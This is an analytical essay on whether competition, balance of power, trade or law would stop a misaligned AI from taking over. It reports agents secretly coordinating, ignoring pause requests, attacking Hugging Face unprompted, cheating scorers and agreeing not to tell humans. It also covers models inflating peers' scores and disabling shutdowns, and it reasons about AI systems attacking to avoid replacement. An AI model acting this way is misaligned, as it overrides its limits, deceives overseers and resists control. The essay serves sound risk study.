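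Nobody knows how large a gap would be decisive. To be decisive, a lead in AI has to become a lead in hacking, weapons or influence. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra proposes a useful measure of part of this conversion: how many years of ordinary progress in physical technology AI would bring about in one calendar year. If the number is ten, a six-month lead could eventually be worth five years of technology. If testing and manufacturing keep the number near one, the same lead is worth about six months, and the leader would have to win through hacking or persuasion.

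The leader's progress also slows once its software approaches the best that its hardware allows. Its rivals then catch up, unless it has already used its lead to stop them.

### The gaps in late 2026

Public models from the leading American companies are close in capability. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166 points. Three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. At the past rate of 15 points per tenfold increase in training compute, its eight-point lead over the Google model corresponds to about 3.4 times as much training compute.

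Other comparisons concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes each open model's score on a common index and counts the days since a public closed model first reached it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes the same comparison for hacking skills. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave rougher figures for the whole field in an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

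| Comparison | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Among leading US companies | rarely more than a few months | Amodei |
| Best Chinese open-weight model behind the best public model | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best US open-weight model behind the best public model | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight model behind closed models, hacking only | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Chinese open-weight models behind the US frontier | 4 months | Mozilla |
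| Chinese models behind US companies | rarely more than 6–12 months | Amodei |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn that every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made, so a single set gives a misleading history of the gap. The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. The leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until the next release.

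The more serious problem is that Raschka and Barry can only compare models available outside the companies. Anthropic's unreleased November model scores well above Fable 5.2. If the leader holds a model for three months before releasing it, and the follower releases its own immediately, a measured lag of three months is really six. A takeover scenario that starts inside a company depends on this longer lag.

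Computing power is distributed much less evenly than benchmark scores. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 (何, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, 2026). China has about 18% of the chips, but many are weaker models. It has only three of the more than 60 very large AI data centres that Epoch AI counted in July 2026 (Liang, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, 2026). That count includes some still under construction. Within the United States, no single company dominates, and even OpenAI had no more than about 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

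China's developers are a few months behind America's, with roughly a seventh as much new computing power. This is good evidence that ideas have been spreading, because developers who had to rediscover everything on so few chips would probably be much further behind.

### What narrows and widens a lead

A follower needs much less compute than the leader, because developers spend a large part of their research compute finding out what to train. A follower that learned the finished recipe could skip most of that search. It might learn the recipe from a published paper, an open-weight model, or an engineer who changes employers and remembers which ideas failed.

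A company that is behind can also train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, the researcher Roger Dearnaley suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are starting to fall behind as a result. Raschka's figures don't show a growing gap yet. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind.

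A rival could erase a lead almost immediately by stealing a model's weights, which would give it the result of all the research behind the model without having to understand any of it. The thief would still need chips to run the model. With a seventh of the owner's computing power, it could run only about a seventh as many copies, and the owner would then begin to pull ahead again. Chips also move illegally. Epoch AI found trade data suggesting that smugglers had brought $3 billion worth into China through Malaysia, or about 86,000 chips at the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus.

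Secrecy, by contrast, helps the leader stay ahead, especially when a company uses its best model only for its own research, because outsiders can't distil a model without querying it. Automation may also close the oldest leak, in which researchers take what they know to a competitor, because AI systems will do more of the research and fewer humans will know how the newest methods work.

A company that did this would resemble UberTool, except that Hanson's imaginary firm spends millions, while Anthropic's computing bill is close to $40 billion a year. To pay such bills, developers have to keep customers and investors interested. A company can hold back its best model as long as its older ones still sell, but a company with a competitor only three months behind will soon have to release something better or lose revenue. A longer lead therefore makes secrecy easier. It also lets the company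 move chips from serving customers to research, which lengthens the lead further.

### Why scarce computing power favours big owners

Suppose several companies have equal numbers of chips and researchers, and one develops AI researchers that get ten times as much done. If research depended on labour alone, that company would move ten times as fast, and a six-month lead would turn into 60 months of progress at the old pace. If experiments matter as much as labour and are hard to replace (σ = 0.71), the company moves only 2.4 times as fast, and the same lead is worth less than 15 months. A competitor with ordinary researchers could keep up by having 2.4 times as many of them and 2.4 times as many chips.

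If compute is a severe bottleneck, a single system gains less from being highly intelligent, and several large chip owners can keep their systems close in capability. This supports Hanson's view that no one system would get far ahead over Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI in a basement that outpaces all its rivals.

But a compute bottleneck also keeps most companies and countries out of the race. Hanson's list of factors includes the number of competitors, because the best tends to exceed the second best by more when there are fewer of them. When chips are scarce, a leader also gains more by acquiring them than by using them cleverly. If it bought, commandeered or hacked its rivals' data centres, it would speed up its own research while stopping theirs. The bottleneck therefore worsens the danger behind Yudkowsky's point about poorly defended computers.

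A misaligned system inside one of the large owners starts with all of these advantages. How the other owners' systems would respond is a separate question.

### Slowing down

A company with a lead could spend the extra time on safety. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Amodei called for slower progress two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that risk prevention needed time to keep up.

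On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had taken a small step alone by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing capabilities to other projects, including alignment, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

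The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and the better methods it produces can be used in the later run. The delay may still serve Anthropic's stated purpose, since the security and alignment teams get the full six weeks. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply reached a natural break between training runs, which outsiders cannot check.

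Amodei's second measure applies to the feedback loop itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes a law under which a company must wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Lifland estimated the effects, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to calculate the delay to superintelligence:

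| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The total delay is longer than a single waiting period because the wait recurs with each generation. It stays modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree well, but both come from the same forecasting group's modelling, so their agreement does not confirm either one.

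If only one company adopted the 60-day wait, it would lose 126 days by these figures, more than the 93-day gap between the best public model and the best Chinese open-weight model. Even the 14-day wait would use up 40% of that gap. If every developer waited equally, leads would stay the same in time but shrink in capability. In the six-month lead example, holding everyone to twice the old pace instead of four times would cut the gap from 24 months of progress to 12. A shared limit therefore makes a decisive strategic advantage less likely even if no follower catches up.

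annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how such a rule could work. A developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a legal minimum of 10 days, rising perhaps to 90, the company may use that version only for safety tests. It may continue training the model in the meantime, and the auditor can allow early use in an emergency. The rule still depends on somebody noticing a model that the developer never declared.

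Critics think waits of this length are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wants it to stop. Lifland also favours an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

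They disagree mostly about how long safety research needs. If a few extra months are enough, the leading developer can use its lead to do the research. If it takes many years, no developer has a long enough lead, and only an agreement that includes China could provide the time. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline wouldn't limit what either country builds.

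## Whether rival AI systems would restrain a misaligned one

According to the balance-of-power argument, if no developer gets far ahead, other AI systems of similar strength would restrain a misaligned one. These systems will have different goals, and at least some will faithfully serve people. A system that took control would prevent the others, or their owners, from getting what they want, so they have a reason to watch for such an attempt and resist it. Together, they should be stronger than any single system.

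Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, pictures a world in which some AI systems trade shares, others direct traffic or try to make Walmart profitable, and their owners sell the work to many buyers. Because no system keeps a private stock of technology, a system somewhat cleverer than any human doesn't gain much power over everyone else. Grace adds that such systems might still take power in the long run.

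The argument depends on four conditions:

1. The rivals are close enough in capability to stop the misaligned system.
2. Their failures are independent, so one system can go wrong without the others going wrong too.
3. The systems that could stop it are willing to do so, and don't ignore it or join it.
4. Defence is not much harder than attack.

### Combined strength

Suppose a system's strength depends on how many copies of itself it can run, which is its number of chips times the efficiency of its algorithms. If a leader has 15% of the world's AI chips and everyone's software is equally good, its rivals are together almost six times as strong. But in the growth model's explosive case, a three-month lead could make the leader's algorithms nine times as efficient. The leader would then be about 1.6 times as strong as all its rivals combined (0.15 × 9 = 1.35, against 0.85). This calculation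 overstates the rivals' strength, because it assumes that they act as one and can use every other chip in the world.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. That would help with the first condition but do little for the second if all those parties ran the same few models.

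### Failures that come together

Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of producing a misaligned system. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five systems are misaligned is 1 in 3,125. But if half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share, such as a training method that rewards deception without anyone noticing, that chance rises to at least 10%, which is more than 300 times as high.

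Developers use the Transformer architecture, train on much of the same web text, and use similar post-training. If their safety tests also have the same gap, when one company misses a flaw, the others may miss it too.

Copies of a single model are the extreme case, and in July 2026 some worked together during a hacking test that OpenAI was running with tens of thousands of AI agents. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat the test's automatic scorer.

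About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own results but give the others useful information. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls this "peer altruism" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) and notes that the agents didn't free-ride. She also worries that a group like this could recruit later, more capable models. In that case, a company's newer systems would not restrain its older ones.

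The incident is strong evidence that a thousand copies of one model should count as one party in a balance of power. It is much weaker evidence about systems from competing companies, because these agents had the same developer, similar tasks and the same obstacle. METR also notes that the agents may have taken one another's requests as instructions.

The agents were far from fully united. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that ignored requests to pause and interfered with each other's work. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Their refusal did not stop the others, and according to *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the agents unanimously decided not to inform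 a human. OpenAI's timeline fits this, since the company discovered the activity through a security alert, not a warning from an agent.

### Whether AI systems report one another

A rival that notices misbehaviour is useful to humans only if it reports the problem or acts on it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, tested a similar situation. Each model had to assess another model's work or manage its files at a fictional company, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. Although the instructions never mentioned protecting the other model, all eight models tested, from six developers, sometimes protected it, for example by inflating its scores or disabling the shutdown.

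Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that, in one setting, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials. Models also protected peers they had got on badly with, though less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing the task and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal.

These results are evidence against rival systems' independence as well as their willingness to restrain a misaligned one, because models from competing companies failed in the same way. But the models may have been playing a role in an obviously dramatic story. Google DeepMind found that models in earlier reports resisted shutdown largely because their prompts stressed the importance of reaching a goal, and that the behaviour almost disappeared without such language. Song says her team's prompts contained no such language.

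Her team had not yet tested whether models would do the same to save a human employee's job. If they would, the cause may be a general reluctance to cause harm, and the behavior would then be little evidence of whether AI systems side with one another against people. Saving another model from deletion is also a much smaller step than helping it seize power.

METR had a milder problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face records. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no evidence that the model was lying, but could not rule this out. Either way, a balance of power between AI systems would need observers that are more critical than this one.

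### Collusion in experiments

Rival AI systems can cooperate without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The economists instructed each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could see past prices but had no other way to communicate. The experiment was run 21 times with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. With one prompt, total profits came close to those of a monopoly.

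High prices can last because of how the experiment's demand formula sets profits. Each firm earns about 22 per round when both price competitively and about 34 when both charge the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts its rival can earn about 41, but if the rival responds with low prices, both fall back to 22. Undercutting then gains about 7 once and loses more than 11 in every later round. The agents wrote about the danger of price wars in their plans, and when the economists inserted a sentence about this danger into an agent's plans, the agent set higher prices. According to an August 2026 version of the paper, the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

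These agents served their owners well, so the experiment does not show disloyalty. But the arrangement came at the expense of customers, whom no agent in the market represented. Competition between AI systems may likewise fail to protect people who are not party to it.

Newer experiments offer models an explicit alliance. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered twelve models a secret communication channel or secret strategic hints in two four-player games. The offer stated that the tool was unfair to the other players. Ten models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but this changed when the offer no longer mentioned unfairness:

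| Model | Secret channel, described as unfair | Secret channel, neutral wording | Secret hints, described as unfair | Secret hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused fair tools that every player could use, so its original refusals are weak evidence of a sense of fairness.

In one result that supports the balance-of-power argument, a single unwilling system blocked most of GPT-4.1's attempts to form an alliance. An alliance needed the partner's consent, and GPT-4.1 chose Claude in 97% of its offers to share the hints. Claude always refused, so only 3% of the attempts succeeded. But GPT-4.1 had no memory of its earlier offers, and a system that remembered the refusals would presumably have asked a different partner.

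The games reward players for beating one another, so a model may treat secret alliances as part of the game. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead used tasks in which all the agents were supposed to work together, such as assigning software jobs or moving hospital patients. It gave two agents a private channel and measured how much the pair's choices harmed the group. Most of the nineteen models showed some collusion without any prompting. However, agents often planned to collude and then didn't act on the plan, so judging by their messages alone would exaggerate the danger. Collusion can also sound much like ordinary teamwork. In one example of unprompted messages, an agent tells its partner which job it will take and suggests that they avoid duplicating work.

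### The colonial comparison

None of these experiments involved systems known to have lasting goals that conflict with human control. For systems that do have such goals, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that several groups may well compete for power but would very likely still coordinate to disempower humans. He draws a comparison with European colonial powers, which fought one another constantly, as did members of the same conquistador expeditions, yet subdued peoples across several continents. He expects the AI systems to negotiate an end to their own conflict and to look like a single system to humans.

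Misaligned systems could cooperate against humans even if they had different goals. Suppose that two such systems both expect humans to shut them down eventually. Each would prefer to remove the humans and toss a coin for control of the world, since a 50% chance is better than none. Humans could try to break up the alliance by offering one system a better deal, but this would work only if that system trusted them to honor it.

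The comparison with colonial history shows that rivalry among strong powers does not reliably protect weaker ones, though it sometimes has. Siam stayed independent between British and French territory, and Ethiopia defeated Italy in 1896 partly with weapons bought from European powers.

The colonial powers also had farms, arsenals and shipyards at home, out of reach of the people they attacked, whereas AI systems run on chips in buildings that humans own and maintain. Humans also train AI systems and can try to make at least some of them loyal, while colonised peoples had no say in how their conquerors were raised. These differences make the comparison weakest today. It will become stronger if AI systems become self-sufficient or if developers can no longer tell which systems are loyal.

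### Drexler's case against collusion

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has made the most detailed case that collusion is avoidable. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. He proposes getting superintelligent results from many separate services, each performing a limited task. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument for systems that only answer questions. He argues that collusion gets harder as the systems differ more in knowledge, abilities and roles, so people could use their answers without trusting any one of them.

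Suppose one system designs a power grid and 20 others check it for faults, so that a hidden flaw survives only if none of them reports it. If each checker has an independent 10% chance of reporting the flaw, it survives 12% of the time, or 0.5% of the time with 50 checkers. But if the checkers are copies that always make the same choice, it survives 90% of the time, however many there are. Drexler's argument therefore depends much more on how different the checkers are from one another than on how many there are.

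Drexler returned to the subject in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), and Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that if 20 systems are much smarter than humans and would all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think humans can set up a situation in which they don't. The systems might not need to communicate, because each could predict how the others would reason. Yudkowsky would rather build one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem than several that monitor each other, because monitoring would require them to be good at thinking about deception.

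Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach would take something like a theorem, and that the term "smart entities" is too vague to support one. A system can be very good at designing a machine or finding a flaw without having preferences about what happens next. He would use such systems to build strong defences before more dangerous systems arrive.

Whether Yudkowsky's or Drexler's argument holds depends on what kind of systems developers build. Yudkowsky's applies to systems with goals that extend beyond the current task, because those systems gain something by conspiring. Drexler's applies best to systems that have nothing to gain from it. Even some people who find Drexler convincing think his approach requires careful design and many systems. They expect that if only two systems argue against each other, collusion will become almost certain as the systems grow more capable.

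The Hugging Face incident suggests that developers are not building the kind of system Drexler had in mind. OpenAI had given the agents limited tasks and tried to keep them apart, but most were copies of one model, many worked for days, and some abandoned their own tasks to help the group. OpenAI believes that the agents' unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training models to work in teams. Teamwork makes agents more useful to customers, so developers have a commercial reason to keep training for it. To use a design like Drexler's, they would have to resist that pressure as well as prevent any scheming by the systems.

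### When attack is easier than defence

Rivals willing to restrain a misaligned AI can still fail if they notice an attack too late or have no way to stop it. OpenAI's agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines the next day. Hugging Face reports that it cut them off on 13 July. OpenAI's own alert came six days later, on 19 July, when the agents were breaking into its internal systems. This supports the idea that independent parties are good at catching attacks, but the agents needed only about a day to gain deep access.

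A company can usually recover from a hack by replacing passwords and repairing its software, but with an engineered pandemic, one attacker could do enormous harm before anyone had a vaccine. Where attack is that much easier than defence, adding rival systems can make a catastrophe more likely, even if it makes a single ruler less likely. If 20 independent systems each have a 2% chance per year of launching an attack that nobody can stop, the chance of at least one such attack is 33% per year, compared with 2% for a single system.

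### No single ruler and no human control

A successful balance of power among AI systems prevents any one of them from ruling the others, but it does not guarantee that humans keep control, because a takeover can involve many systems as easily as one.

Humans could also lose control without a conspiracy. Suppose a company lets its AI system make decisions immediately, while its competitor waits for a manager to approve each one. If the AI's decisions are good enough, the faster company wins customers and the slower one has to copy it. Armies and governments face similar pressure. Each step may be sensible for the people who take it, and rivalry between AI systems speeds up the process.

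Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) raises a related problem with Drexler's vision. AI services will probably be better at goals that are easy to measure, such as clicks or profits, than at vague ones, such as giving users real value. Even a world of obedient, limited systems could therefore strengthen some of society's worst tendencies without empowering ordinary people to the same degree. Grace is more hopeful about ownership. If AI systems receive no wages and their human owners keep the proceeds, the systems do not steadily accumulate money and influence.

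Owning an AI system protects people only while they can use their ownership to control it. A shareholder who can't judge the system's decisions, and whose company would fail without it, doesn't have that control. Control depends mainly on whether people can still replace a system they dislike. Competition between AI developers helps a company that can switch suppliers, but switching won't restore control if every supplier's system resists the same human decisions.

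## Whether trade and law would make a takeover unprofitable

Even if no rival could stop a misaligned AI system, it might still leave people alone. One argument is that it would gain more from trading with humans than from conquering them. Robin Hanson argues that AI systems will need property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same rights would protect human owners. A third argument is that if customers, investors and insurers abandon any developer whose AI is dangerous, a misaligned system may never get far enough to consider a takeover.

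### Gains from trade

It seems obvious that nobody would trade with a partner who is worse at everything. David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage shows that this is wrong. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, explains the theory with two imaginary countries, one of which makes both goods faster than the other:

| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
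|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

In the last row, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both save time, even though Sylvania is slower at making hot dogs, because Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes. In the time each takes to make 10 hot dogs, Freedonia could make 22.5 buns and Sylvania could make only 15.

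In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply this to an AI system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. The system could maintain its own servers better than any technician, but steering repair robots would take computing power away from finding primes. It therefore does better to hire people in exchange for something it can produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine.

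The argument from trade works only if people don't use up whatever the system is short of. A system short of AI chips has a reason to employ people, because they don't need chips to live. But people do need energy, and a system short of energy would do repairs itself because it would use less energy on them than a person would. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a system would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They add that a very capable system might build fusion reactors, after which chips would again be the scarce input.

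### What trade does not guarantee

Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from trade. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* points out that it doesn't determine how they divide the gains. It also doesn't guarantee that the weaker side's share is enough to live on.

The cost of doing a job with AI sets a ceiling on what anyone will pay a person to do it. Binder's central estimate is that one chip matches nearly four human brains, and 80,000 Hours uses a price of $2 an hour to rent a chip. On those figures, an hour of human thinking would be worth little more than 50 cents, assuming that AI systems use their computing power as well as people do. The economist Noah Smith, whom Salib and Goldstein cite, expects AI's time to become too valuable to spend on ordinary jobs. If a chip could earn $1,000 an hour doing work that only AI can do, the ceiling would be more than $250 an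 hour. However, such prices would also fund many new chips, and as these arrived, the rental price would fall back towards the cost of making them. High wages would last only while demand for AI labour exceeded what chip factories could supply.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* gives a more hopeful reply, arguing that people are not close substitutes for AI as horses were for engines, and that humans who own AI systems will spend some of their profits on things other humans make. But this assumes that humans still own the AI systems, and a takeover would end that ownership.

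Yudkowsky's main objection is that the stronger party can take the weaker one's resources. In the example, trade saves Freedonia one hour of work out of 26. If Freedonia could use Sylvania's land and energy to support just two extra hours of its own production, seizing them would be worth more than trading, leaving aside the resources spent on conquest. *Comparative advantage and AI* notes that Ricardo's theorem compares trading with being left alone, so one side could still do even better by killing the other and taking its property. European colonists, for example, took Native Americans' land despite trading with them.

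Needing very little would not keep people safe either. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to spare that sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't hand it over unless he wants something in return that he can't get more cheaply elsewhere. In the *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

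So trade protects people only if something else already makes conquest expensive, which is also the conclusion of *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*.

### The price of fighting

Political scientists have a standard model for comparing conquest with a deal. Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why wars recur even though they are costly. Two states that could foresee the likely result of a war should both prefer to divide what they are disputing in line with that result and save the cost of fighting.

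Suppose an AI system and humanity dispute resources worth 100, the winner takes everything, and a war costs each side 15. With a 60% chance of winning, fighting is worth 60 − 15 = 45 to the AI, so it should accept any secure deal that gives it more than 45:

| AI's chance of winning | Value of fighting to the AI | Value of fighting to humans | AI shares that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
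| 60% | 45 | 25 | 45 to 75 |
| 95% | 80 | −10 | 80 to 100 |

In this model, both rows allow a peaceful deal that is better than war, but the terms are much worse for humans at 95%. At that level, they keep at most 20, and a determined negotiator could leave them with almost nothing, so the existence of a deal is not very reassuring.

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states still fight. They may misjudge each other's strength, because each has a motive to bluff, or they may be unable to trust each other's promises. The first reason already applies to AI systems that hide their abilities in tests. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a general right to privacy, partly because humans who can't tell how strong a system is can't tell what deal it would accept.

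### Promises from a system that is growing stronger

The second problem is worse, because nobody could enforce an agreement once the AI was strong enough to break it. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 60% this year and will be 95% next year, and it offers to split everything equally and permanently. Next year it could get 80 by fighting, so it would have good reason to demand at least that much, leaving humans with 20 or less. Fighting now is worth 25 to them, so they should reject the offer, even though an equal split would be better for both sides than a war. The AI would therefore gain from being able to bind itself to the agreement.

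More generally, the side that expects to weaken should fight early if the coming shift in power is larger than the two sides' combined losses from war. Here the shift is 35 points and the losses are 30. This comparison uses only the long-run shares and ignores what each side would receive during the first year of peace. Salib and Goldstein call the pattern a Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

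For humans, striking early would mean switching the AI systems off. The economic cost of doing so is low while few businesses depend on them but rises every year, so people may miss the period when a shutdown would have been worth it.

The AI can also be the side that expects to weaken. A model whose developer plans to replace it within months will soon have no chance of winning a conflict, and a human promise to respect its interests after that would also be hard to enforce. Such a model may gamble on an attack that a system with a secure future would reject.

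Peace is easier to keep when both sides would lose more by fighting. If an attack would destroy the chip factories, or kill the people who run them, the AI's losses from fighting might be 40 instead of 15. Even with a 95% chance of winning, fighting would then be worth only 55 to it, so humans could keep up to 45 in a peaceful settlement. The two sides' combined losses of 55 would also exceed the 35-point shift in power, so neither would gain by striking first. People have this bargaining power because the AI depends on their labour, and it shrinks as robots take over the work. If the AI no longer depended on people, had a 99% chance of winning and expected losses of only 2, fighting would be worth 97 to it.

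Salib and Goldstein suggest deliberately keeping a takeover very harmful to the AI, for example with an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI took over. Most ordinary computing uses other hardware, so people would lose less than the AI would. But such a system could go off by accident, and a misaligned AI would have a strong reason to disable it before attacking.

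### Property law among AI systems

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson compares the far future to a country where people might retire. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they look for a place that respects their property, and they needn't care much about what their neighbours want from life. He argues that advanced AI systems would need law to settle disputes with one another, and that if they used the same law with humans, people could live comfortably on a tiny share of a vast economy. This argument doesn't rely on humans being useful or dangerous.

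In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson argues that enforcing contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties would be easier and safer than designing AI systems with provably good values. He also argues that there are many successful examples in history.

The argument depends on AI systems being unable to rob humans without endangering their own property. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which offers some support for this. It seized the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant, because a lender lost the loan if the borrower went to prison, and the whole country's trade suffered. But the Inquisition carried on, since it kept the money while other people bore most of the losses.

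AI systems could also limit the alarm by choosing a clear boundary, such as a rule that humans can't own property. This rule would threaten no AI system, just as many slave-owning societies effectively protected the property of free citizens. The boundary would be harder to defend if AI systems expected to become obsolete themselves, because a rule that lets the strong rob the weak would eventually apply to them too. Matthew Barnett expects them to adopt norms against harming less capable agents for this reason. Those norms would help humans only if the AI systems cared about their own fate after being surpassed and counted humans as members of the same group.

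*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* raises the different objection that even if law worked perfectly, living under it beside indifferent AI systems would be worth far less to people than having AI systems that wanted them to flourish. That is a reason to keep working on AI systems' values, but it doesn't show that law would fail as a fallback.

### Contract and property rights for AI systems

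Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think that present law makes conflict more likely. An AI system is its developer's property, so the developer may delete or retrain it at will, and a misaligned system has nothing to lose by resisting. They describe the situation with illustrative payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
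| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have if neither attacked. A treaty can't solve this prisoner's dilemma because no court would be left to punish the winner.

A law against deleting AI systems wouldn't reliably help either. It makes the AI better off only by making humans worse off, so the AI would expect humans to repeal it. It also works only for some payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans who gave up the 1,000 needed to keep the AI peaceful would do no better than if they left it alone.

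Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. Courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for medical research, and both sides gain from each one. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more to an AI system than a successful attack worth 5,000. Rights would also give AI systems something to lose, so courts could fine them or bar them from certain business. AI systems would not get the right to improve or copy themselves freely, because either could upset the balance of power.

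The figure of 1,667 trades is correct only if future gains count as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just require more trades, but this is too optimistic. If each trade has more than a 0.06% chance of being the last, the expected total never reaches 5,000, however many trades the partners plan. A pair that traded once a day would need to expect peace to last about four and a half years. Faster trade would make this condition easier to meet, but it would be harder to meet if the AI expected to be replaced by a newer model.

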